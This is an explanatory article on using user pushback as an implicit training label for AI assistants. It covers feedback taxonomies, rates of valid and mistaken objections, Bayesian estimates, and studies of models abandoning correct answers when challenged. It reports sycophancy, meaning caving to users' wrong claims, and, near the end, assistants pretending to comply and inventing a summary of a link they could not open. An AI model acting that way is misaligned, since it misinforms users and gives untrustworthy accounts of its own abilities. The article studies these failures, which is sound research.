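# User pushback as evidence that an AI's answer was wrong

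## What counts as pushback, and how does it become a training label?

Pushback is a user's message after an AI assistant's answer that says or implies the answer was wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether 1900 was a leap year. The assistant says no, and the user replies, "That's wrong. 1900 divides by four." The assistant was right, because in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user correctly applied the divide-by-four rule but missed the exception for century years.

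Developers are interested in such messages because an assistant's answers seldom come with a grade. A company can pay people to rate answers, but that is slow and expensive, and users comment on answers all day without being asked. Researchers use the term *implicit feedback* for evidence about an answer's quality that comes from what users say or do next, rather than from a requested rating. A developer who treats "That's wrong" as a label on the previous answer gets a free training example, but in the leap-year case the label is false.

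### The forms pushback takes

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into one positive category and four negative ones. It counts a message as feedback only if the message refers to the model's last response.

| Category | What the user does | In the leap-year conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Thank you!" |
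| Repeat or rephrase | Puts the request again | "I mean the year 1900. Did February have 29 days?" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and says something about it or how to fix it | "That's wrong. 1900 divides by four." |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and stops there | "That's incorrect." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for more detail or confirmation | "Are you sure?" |

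The negative categories differ in how useful they are to a developer. A correction identifies something to fix, while "That's incorrect" is only evidence, though fairly strong, that the answer was wrong. When a user rephrases a question, the developer can end up with two answers to essentially the same request, which can serve as a training comparison if the second is better. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors acknowledge that this improvement is an assumption.

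"Are you sure?" doesn't fit the taxonomy neatly. Like "That's incorrect", it challenges the answer without offering a reason or another answer. The taxonomy files it under clarification, which its creators consider milder because a user who asks for more may think the answer was on the right track. Annotators run into borderline cases like this. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same categories to whole conversations. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.74 when choosing only between positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 when using all the categories.

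### Facts, instructions and taste

The taxonomy records how a user objects, but not what the objection is about. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a follow-up may mean that the response was incorrect, failed to follow an instruction, or did not suit the user's preferences. In its example of an instruction not being followed, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The leap-year user might have made that complaint too, or might have found a one-word "No" curt, which is a matter of preference.

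The user has the last word on matters of taste, such as whether an answer was too curt for them. Users have similar authority over what they were asking for, since they wrote the request and know what they wanted from it. But people misremember what they typed, so the log is better evidence of whether the request actually contained the words "yes or no". OpenAI builds some of the user's authority into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the February version, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). The October version separates defaults that users or developers can override from root-level rules (OpenAI, 2025), so the assistant isn't obliged to supply something just because a user wants it.

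Facts, by contrast, do not depend on anyone's preferences. February 1900 had 28 days even if a user would prefer 29. Users can have excellent evidence about facts. Someone who has run the model's code and pasted in the error message knows something the model did not. But their pushback is then informative because of that evidence, which is limited to what they were in a position to see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a study of small models that learn from their users' reactions, notes that "a reaction carries no information the user did not have".

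The distinction matters for training because pushback with the same wording can be about any of the three subjects. In a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says it should be vegan. The taxonomy classes this as "make aware with correction", the same category as the leap-year complaint. Yet the recipe was a good answer to the original question, and a developer who trained on the complaint would push the model towards giving everyone vegan recipes. They therefore had a language model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It kept 47.9% of the cases and rejected the rest as no basis for changing the answer for everyone. A person who reviewed 165 of its verdicts marked 86.1% of them correct.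 This kind of filter can remove the vegan request, but it may let through a false complaint like the leap-year one, which would apply to everyone if it were true.

### Right or wrong, challenged or not

For questions of fact, the answer is right or wrong and the user either objects or does not. That gives four cases.

| | User pushes back | User lets the answer pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer was wrong** | Valid correction (a share *h* of wrong answers) | Missed error (1 − *h*) |
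| **Answer was right** | Mistaken correction (a share *f* of right answers) | Unchallenged right answer (1 − *f*) |

The hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong answers that draw pushback. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that draw it. If *h* were 1 and *f* were 0, pushback would be a perfect label. The leap-year exchange belongs in the bottom left cell.

A developer can see from a chat log whether the user pushed back, but has to guess whether the answer was wrong, so errors that users don't object to are easy to overlook. The patterns behind the negative categories come from an earlier study by Petrak and colleagues of how users respond to errors. That study also had a pattern called "Ignore and Continue", for users who pass over a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reasonably dropped it in 2024, because nobody can recognise it without already knowing that the answer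 was wrong.

Users can also thank an AI for a wrong answer. Kongsilp fine-tuned a small model every night on its own attempts that a second model had judged successful from the simulated user's reaction. In one set of tasks, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database where the work was supposed to happen. The second model read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the training examples it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading tone better would not have helped, because the customers were sincere.

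Refusals are a common source of cases in the mistaken-correction cell. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, examined follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and GPT models, and found users objecting when the model had correctly declined a sensitive request. Such objections reflect real disappointment, but they are poor evidence of whether the model should have refused.

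### One message, two decisions

When a user replies, "That's wrong. 1900 divides by four," the model must either keep its answer or change it. The developer must later decide whether to train against the original answer, which means making the model less likely to give it again.

The right reply to the user and the right training label can differ. The user who wants vegan pasta should get a vegan recipe, but the developer shouldn't train against the original one. When the user complains that they asked for a yes or no, the model should shorten its answer, and the developer should train it to follow such instructions. The leap-year model should stand by "no" and explain the rule about centuries. The developer shouldn't train against "no" either, but might still learn from the exchange. The bare "no" left out part of the rule, and the user probably wouldn't have objected if the answer had mentioned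 that century years must be divisible by 400.

A training update based on pushback affects everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a model that wrongly gives in during a conversation misinforms only one person. But the developer has time to verify the pushback before training on it, by checking a calendar, running the code or comparing what many users said about similar answers.

Some systems nonetheless tie the two decisions together. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes prompts that turn users' replies into short rules and then have a model revise its first answer to fit. The same revision prompt is used to prepare training data and to revise answers when the system is in use, and it instructs the model to follow the suggestion. A faulty rule such as "treat years divisible by four as leap years" would therefore introduce errors into both the training data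 and the revised answers unless another step stopped it. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues ties the decisions even more closely, because its training signal comes from the change in the model's own output probabilities when the user's next message is added to its input.

### The training behind the label

Preference training makes responses that people preferred more likely and the others less likely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects people's preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

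The reward model is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. It stands in for the raters, who could not possibly read everything a model produces during training. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the usual data are pairs: an annotator sees two answers to one query and picks the better. The usual statistical model of that choice, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score *r* and sets the chance that the annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

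P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores predict that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a wide gap makes them almost certain to choose the higher-scoring one. The score therefore measures what people choose, and it tracks correctness to the extent that people choose correct answers.

An LLM (large language model) judge is a model that grades or compares other models' responses. According to Lambert, LLM judges became usable with GPT-4-class models. They are far cheaper than people, and developers now use them at several steps in turning conversation logs into training labels, including deciding whether a user was complaining.

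Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert traces it partly to the people who supply preference data, who may reward agreement without being instructed to. He also reports a question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, but this isn't possible with pushback, because the person who objects is always the person who asked. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an example from a deployed product, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against the company's own Model Spec. Training on logs might contribute to sycophancy. If the leap-year model apologises and agrees that 1900 was a leap year, the user may well say "Thank you!", and the false answer would get a positive label.

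### From chat log to update

The developer splits a large log of conversations into examples, each containing the conversation so far, the model's answer, and the user's next message. A language model with written instructions then usually picks out the messages that contain feedback. The prompt in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) lists cues such as the words "no", "not" and "undo", and negative sentiment generally. The paper hypothesises that a model can recognise a complaint even about a task it cannot do itself. This means that detection can work without anyone checking whether the complaint is right.

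Detection also introduces errors. In conversations where a hand count found 101 pieces of feedback, the 2024 method of Don-Yehiya and her co-authors flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. The detector was Mixtral-8x7B, now an old model, and some of the false positives were debatable, so the figures are better evidence about early pipelines than about what a current model could do.

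Designers have chosen different defaults for ambiguous messages. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* has its detector lean negative when a message sounds neutral. Peng and colleagues have theirs label a message neutral unless the evidence is strong, and they discard the remaining neutral cases. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, sort prompts into refinements, which count against the answer, and follow-ups, which count as a sign that the user got what they wanted. Under this last scheme, an answer containing an error the user missed is counted as good whenever the user sends a follow-up.

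The remaining steps turn a detected reaction into a number and use that number to update a model. *WildReward* provides a complete example. A language model sorts each follow-up into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. The neutral class is dropped, and the other four become quality scores from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. About 186,000 scored answers then train a reward model, which guides preference training of a language model. The leap-year complaint would most naturally count as error correction and give the answer "no" a 2.

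Peng and colleagues check some complaints before using them. A language model reviews negative reactions to refusals and corrects the label where the refusal was justified, which happened about 572 times. To test this step, they trained their smaller reward model without it. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on a benchmark of sensitive requests, where the refusal is the better response, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is better. Correcting a few hundred labels therefore greatly improved accuracy on refusals but lowered it on harmless requests, and even a small number of mistaken corrections can evidently have a large effect. The check covers only refusals. The researchers inspected 100 finished examples and saw little noise, but no step in the pipeline checks factual claims, such as whether 1900 was a leap year.

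## How often is the user who objects mistaken?

When nobody checks users' factual complaints, the number of false labels depends on what share of those complaints target correct answers. Researchers have counted objections in some detail but have seldom checked whether the person objecting was right.

### What the chat logs record

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They drew 34 of the conversations at random from WildChat and took the rest from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from a site where people compare models. The table gives the share of messages that contained feedback, positive or negative.

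| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Little of the later feedback was praise, but not all of the rest disputed an answer, since the count includes rephrased requests and requests for more detail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, so a high rate was to be expected. Their own 2024 sample gives a better idea of how common feedback is. Of the 223 conversations left after filtering, 77 contained feedback. Users gave 101 pieces of feedback in total. In 31 of these, they told the model outright that it had made an error. In 37 they repeated or rephrased the request, in 24 they asked for clarification, and in 9 they responded positively.

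People can label these reactions fairly consistently. On about 54 conversations, two members of Liu's team reached a kappa of 0.70 when deciding whether a message contained feedback. The language model they tried, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse. When it had to label every message in a conversation, it answered that yes-or-no question correctly 41.6% of the time. It found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of what it flagged was feedback. Most messages in the set did contain feedback, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been more accurate.

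The 41.6% figure warrants some caution, because the same model scored 55.4% on a harder task in which it also had to tell positive from negative feedback. One set of labels couldn't produce both scores, since every correct answer to the harder question is also a correct answer to the easier one. The two scores presumably come from separate runs, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. Even so, a developer can't assume that an automatic count of objections is close to the true count.

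Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, also object often. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, searched 16,000 agent sessions for words that signal a correction and found them in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message. Those sessions averaged almost 26 user messages, so the figure is a poor guide to how often users object to any one answer. About 7,000 corrections concerned context the agent had lost, and only 316 concerned invented information. Users are in a good position to know what they told the agent earlier, so they are probably mistaken less often here than in disputes over facts.

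None of these studies recorded whether the user was right. Liu and colleagues tried to rule out some other reasons for complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses whether the user's reaction was positive, negative or picked at random, so they can't explain much of the negative feedback. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to complaints were written slightly worse than random ones, which suggests that some users were complaining about problems caused by their own unclear requests. The researchers conclude that most negative feedback results from unsatisfying answers. But a correct answer can also be unsatisfying, like the bare "no" in the leap-year conversation.

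### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

Measuring the mistaken share directly would require taking a random sample of objections and checking each disputed answer against an independent source. No published study appears to have done this. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest. It selected WildChat replies in which the assistant openly disagreed with or openly endorsed a position the user had stated. In 1,777 of these conversations, the user wrote back. A language model judged whether the user's next message was pushback, which included doubting the assistant and insisting on one's own position. A language model also rated whether the assistant's position had been correct.

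| What the assistant did | Rater of correctness | Pushback when the assistant was right (*f*) | Pushback when it was wrong (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Disagreed with the user (144 cases) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 26.6% |

Users objected more often when the assistant was wrong, but in the two larger samples the gap was only about five percentage points. Their objections depended more on whether the assistant had contradicted them.

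Huang does not report the share of objecting users who were mistaken, but the published rates allow an estimate. Of the 28 users who pushed back in the cases Opus rated, 11 (39%) were disputing a position that Opus considered correct. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the rater, the share is roughly 60% to 75%. The overall pushback rates (20.5% after disagreement and 8.2% after endorsement) are close to the rates for right positions, which is possible only if most positions were right. The two raters' results differ so much partly because Opus considered the assistant wrong in 44% of its cases, and more objections are valid when more answers are wrong.

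These estimates are fragile. The two raters agreed only moderately on correctness (a kappa of 0.52), and random errors in that rating would make the two pushback rates look more alike than they are. Answers rated wrong often contained an unwarranted disagreement or refusal rather than a false fact. The correctness comparison was not part of the study's original plan, and it leaves out users who gave up and left. Every user in the sample had also taken a position before the assistant answered, so they had more to defend than someone who asks about 1900 without any view of the answer.

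The study also warns against estimating *h* and *f* with a language model that plays the user. Its main simulator, based on a GPT model, disputed 21.1% of the right disagreements and 48.8% of the wrong ones, and 16.2% of the right endorsements and 58.1% of the wrong ones. The simulator's responses reflected knowledge that real users lacked. In one conversation, a user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the horizon takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator refuted the user's claim instead of defending it. A developer who relied on such a simulator would greatly overestimate how well users catch errors.

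### Errors that pass and right answers that people reject

The other evidence bears on one of the two rates at a time. The largest source for *h* is *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it labeled 62,557 as having some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in 9%. In one common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, the model states a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

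Users objected in about a fifth of failed conversations, but that figure includes conversations with only one user message, which leave no room for an objection. These made up 63% of all conversations. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is more relevant to a developer who learns from follow-up messages, though it probably overstates how often users object to wrong answers. It counts whole conversations, so one complaint about five wrong answers makes the failure visible. It also includes other kinds of failure, such as responses that miss the user's goal.

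An older data set is consistent with users reacting to few of a chatbot's errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot that contained 48 annotated errors and only 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece of feedback concerned a different error, users reacted to only 23% of the errors. The researchers suspect that people give newer models more feedback because they can talk to them more naturally.

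Potts and Sudhof also tested whether better models would change the results by giving 2,000 of the original single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in the failure rate is informative, but the invisibility of the remaining failures tells us little or nothing, because no user saw the new responses or had a chance to complain.

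The best evidence for *f* comes from an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In it, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in random order. The questions were hard and asked about specific facts, such as which country has the most forest per person. Participants could question the chatbot further or search the web before choosing.

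People rejected some right answers and accepted some wrong ones. Based on the intercepts of the fitted statistical models, an average participant using the plainer of two chatbots would reject a right answer about 25% of the time and a wrong one about 65% of the time. The margins of error are wide (roughly 7% to 58% for right answers and 45% to 80% for wrong ones). Both figures are also too high to use as *f* and *h*, because the experimenters picked questions for which web sources are misleading and required an answer to each. In a real chat, someone who doubts an answer can look elsewhere and say nothing.

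*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier spreadsheet studies in which people were also far more likely to accept an incorrect computed value than to reject a correct one. So the typical user misses many errors but rarely objects to a correct answer. How often that user's objections are valid also depends on how many of the answers are correct. If most are, even a low rate of objecting to correct answers can produce many mistaken objections.

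### Why the same users become a worse error detector

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A share (1 − *a*)*h* of all answers are wrong and draw pushback, and a share *af* are right and draw pushback. Together these make up all the pushback there is. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer was wrong, given that the user objected:

P(wrong | pushback) = (1 − *a*)*h* / [(1 − *a*)*h* + *af*].

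The mistaken share is one minus this number.

Suppose users object to 40% of wrong answers (*h* = 0.40) and 5% of right ones (*f* = 0.05). If a model with 90% accuracy gives them 1,000 answers, they object to 40 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 85 objections, 40 are valid, so P(wrong | pushback) is 0.47, and a developer who treated every objection as proof of an error would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

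Now suppose the developer improves the model to 98% accuracy, and users object to right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They object to 8 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the 980 right ones, so only 8 of the 57 objections are valid, and P(wrong | pushback) falls to 0.14. It falls because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to dispute. The total number of objections drops by only a third, so a developer who tracked only that total would not notice that valid corrections had fallen by 80%.

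The same formula is easier to think with as odds:

odds of wrong after pushback = [(1 − *a*) / *a*] × (*h* / *f*).

An objection is more informative the larger the ratio *h*/*f*, where *h* is the rate at which users object to wrong answers and *f* is the rate at which they object to correct ones. Here the ratio is 8. An objection is more likely to be right than wrong only if *h*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy. That threshold is 9 at 90% accuracy and 49 at 98%. To keep P(wrong | pushback) at 0.47 when accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, users would have to cut their false-alarm rate, *f*, from 5% to about 0.9%.

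The rates from Huang have much lower ratios, between 1.2 and 1.9. The table shows what P(wrong | pushback) would be if those rates held for models of different accuracy, which is a large assumption given how the study chose its conversations.

| Source of *h* and *f* | *a* = 0.75 | *a* = 0.90 | *a* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (0.40 and 0.05) | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Huang, disagreements, rated by Opus | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
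| Huang, endorsements | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Huang, disagreements | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Pushback is still useful for finding errors. In the illustration with the 98% accurate model, an answer is wrong 14% of the time if the user objected and about 1.3% of the time if the user didn't. A developer looking for errors to inspect should therefore start with the answers users objected to. But labeling all of those answers wrong without inspecting them would mislabel the 86% that were correct.

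Automatic detection makes the label even less reliable because false detections fall on right and wrong answers alike. Missing objections at random doesn't have this effect, since it shrinks *h* and *f* in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a detector finds 36% of objections, roughly the recall that Liu and colleagues measured, and also flags 5% of messages that contain no objection, an invented figure. If 90% of answers are right, the chance that a flagged answer is wrong falls from 0.47 to 0.23.

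The calculation holds the hit rate *h* fixed as the model improves, but *h* may fall, because a better model presumably stops making the obvious mistakes first and the ones that remain are harder to spot. *ChatBench* (2025), which studied people answering test questions with an AI's help, offers some support. Its users corrected Llama-3.1-8b, a small model, much more often than they corrected GPT-4o, as measured by the fraction of interactions in which the AI's last answer was wrong and the user still answered correctly. If that fraction is of all interactions, as the wording suggests, the smaller model would score higher simply because it was wrong more often, so the result is consistent with a falling *h* but doesn't establish it.

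### Which objections deserve more weight

Using a single *h* and *f* for all users and questions hides large differences. Expertise should raise *h* and lower *f*, since an expert recognises both errors and right answers, but the evidence covers only rough proxies for expertise. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew various terms to do with AI and chatbots. Those who reported knowing more were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and showed no detectable difference when it was right. But feeling familiar with the subject made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer even when it was wrong. A developer therefore shouldn't give an objection or silence extra weight just because the user seems familiar with the topic.

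Whether users object depends on their habits as well as their knowledge. In the same experiment, 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked websites less and accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, which would lower both *h* and *f*. When the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases, the odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer roughly doubled, so changing a model's tone could change its hit rate even with the same users.

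When a question is hard, people find errors harder to spot and are more inclined to doubt a right answer. In the experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected far more answers, both right and wrong. Applied to the averages above, the fitted coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in this suspicion would raise the rejection rate from about 25% to 61% for right answers and from about 65% to 92% for wrong ones. The ratio of the wrong-answer rate to the right-answer rate would fall from 2.6 to 1.5, so a suspicious user's objection is weaker evidence that the answer was wrong.

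Users are worse at judging answers to hard questions, but the model is also wrong more often on them, so an objection can still be more likely to be right on a hard question than on an easy one. Suppose the model answers 99% of easy questions correctly, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers (*h* = 0.60) and 2% of its right ones (*f* = 0.02). On hard questions, suppose it is right 60% of the time, with *h* = 0.20 and *f* = 0.10. Then P(wrong | pushback) is 0.23 for easy questions and 0.57 for hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer needs to estimate the model's accuracy separately for each kind of question.

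Objections are most credible when the user can test the answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who was told that the mean of some scores was 11 and correctly replied, "isnt it 12.167?" Anyone with the scores can check the mean. When a program crashes, the user also knows something is wrong, even without understanding why. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, and Lv and colleagues found that 36.0% of corrections in agent sessions came after the agent had run a tool. If testing raised *h* to 0.80 and cut *f* to 0.02 (invented figures again), P(wrong | pushback) would be 0.82 at 90% accuracy and still 0.45 at 98%.

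But testing doesn't always show whether code is correct. Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, and correct code can fail because of something on the user's machine. Many people don't test at all. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which novices accepted code suggestions they did not understand.

Common misconceptions are the worst case, because they both raise *f* and lower *h*. In the 1900 example, suppose 60% of the people who ask believe that every year divisible by four is a leap year, 10% know the full rule, and the rest have no opinion. Suppose also that half of those who disagree with an answer say so. If the model correctly answers that 1900 was not a leap year, 30% of users object. If the answer is wrong, 5% do. The ratio *h*/*f* is one sixth, so an objection is evidence that the answer was right. For a model that is right 90% of the time on such questions,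 an objection lowers the chance that the answer was wrong from 10% to under 2%.

Adding more users doesn't help here, since they all make the same mistake. A developer who compared many users' reactions to the two answers would find that more of them preferred "yes".

Nobody seems to have measured how often users object to a correct answer and accept a wrong one, but some of the conditions for it appear in real logs. O'Brien and colleagues examined 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python and found 450 in which the user assumed the assistant could do something it couldn't, such as open a web page or run code. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and in some others it pretended to comply. A user who believes the assistant can read a link has reason to object to an honest "I can't open that" but not to a made-up summary.

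## How do models respond when their answers are challenged?

When a user pushes back, a model can keep its answer or change it, and either can be a mistake. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of right answers that a model changes to wrong ones after pushback. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it changes to right ones. In the leap-year conversation, the model caves if it agrees that 1900 was a leap year.

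Researchers test how models respond to challenges by asking questions with known answers and then raising scripted objections, so they know whether each objection is valid. But many of these tests measure only how often a model abandons a correct answer, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

### From FlipFlop to the models of 2026

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks and followed each answer with a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models changed 46% of their answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) puts the average loss of accuracy at 17%.

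The 46% of answers that changed include wrong answers that became right, so the figure overstates how often models abandoned correct answers. If the 17% drop in accuracy means percentage points, then for every 100 answers, 17 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. At most 31 or 32 of the 46 changes can then have gone from right to wrong, and up to 14 or 15 could have gone the other way. Sharma and colleagues, also in 2023, found sycophancy across several assistants and traced it partly to raters who preferred agreeable answers.

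Later tests challenged models over more turns. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, assigned models a side on 100 debate topics and then disagreed four times in the same words, without giving an argument. In these five-turn debates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, changed sides after 0.83 turns on average, while the 72-billion-parameter version lasted 4.90. The researchers concluded that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant amplifies sycophancy, but in the debates it did so mainly in small models. After the first objection, the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B kept its side 94% of the time and the assistant version 45%, but for the largest Qwen model the same training raised the figure from 89% to 100%. Because the researchers chose the sides, these numbers measure persistence, not accuracy.

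Alnasser and colleagues ran the broadest of the 2026 tests. They objected to answers from 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in 2,310 scenarios that covered facts, explanations and advice. A language model classified the replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another claim in under 2%. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a small model from 2024.

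About 96% of the initial answers to factual questions were right, so a model that changed its answer when challenged was nearly always abandoning a correct one. But only 630 of the scenarios are factual questions, and the published rates combine them with requests for advice, where yielding may be reasonable. For example, a model that recommends a doctor after being told "You're not qualified to advise on this" hasn't made an error.

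Alnasser and colleagues also recorded whether the model apologised, which it did in a third of replies. It kept its claim in 59% of those replies. Apologies became more common as the user's wording became harsher, rising from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. An apology in a log is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, or even that the model changed it.

Models gave way more often when the user supplied a wrong answer and the question was about an image. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason before they answer. The questions involved reading clocks, interpreting pathology slides, solving mathematics problems with figures, and avoiding stereotypes about people in photographs. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, asserted a wrong answer in a second message,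 and asked the model to reconsider. Averaged over five kinds of pressure, the share of right answers that became the user's wrong one was:

| Model | Cave rate |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 10.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 44.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 54.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved quite differently in the two studies. Alnasser and colleagues found that when the user denied a fact, the model stuck to its claims 23 percentage points more often than its own average. Islam and colleagues found that it gave up half of its right answers. One possible reason is that users in the second study always suggested an alternative answer, while those in the first never did, but the second study's use of images instead of text may matter just as much.

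The most widely publicised figure of the year is harder to interpret because accounts differ on what it counts. In November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference, UNESCO and University College London launched a report for which researchers had challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate science. "Eight times out of 10, models pivoted" at the first mild disagreement, according to the passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight in ten of the models changed their responses. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, writes that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection.

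HeadTopics' *유네스코, AI의 기후 정보 분석 한계와 신뢰성 보고* gives the only published figure for how much accuracy falls under repeated pushback, 31 to 35 percentage points, but this Korean aggregator's article credits the work to the wrong London university. If the figure is right, the models can't have lost eight in ten of their right answers, since they started at around 90% accuracy. The reading that best fits Illingworth's account is that when a model gave up a right answer, it usually did so at once.

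The report gives no results by model for this test, so Illingworth tried a similar one on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with nine conversations each. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations each are too few to rank the products, but the results suggest that "eight times out of ten" doesn't describe every assistant.

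### What the objection contains

Most objections combine a stance ("you're wrong") with some content, such as another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then replied to the same first answers with different follow-ups.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
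|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Says the answer is wrong, names the right one | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong, names a wrong one | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |

(The losses in the rows where the user supplies the right answer are mostly errors by the program that matched answers to the key.)

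Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer string in the user's message, not to the user's stance. The table supports this for repair. Stating the right answer fixed 57 errors without any accusation, and adding the accusation raised the number only to 65. For caving, the conclusion is too strong. The model abandoned 60% of its right answers after a bare challenge, almost as many as after a flat statement of a wrong answer and more than twice as many as after an objection that named one. An objection alone is evidently enough to make the model give up many right answers, but it doesn't indicate a better one.

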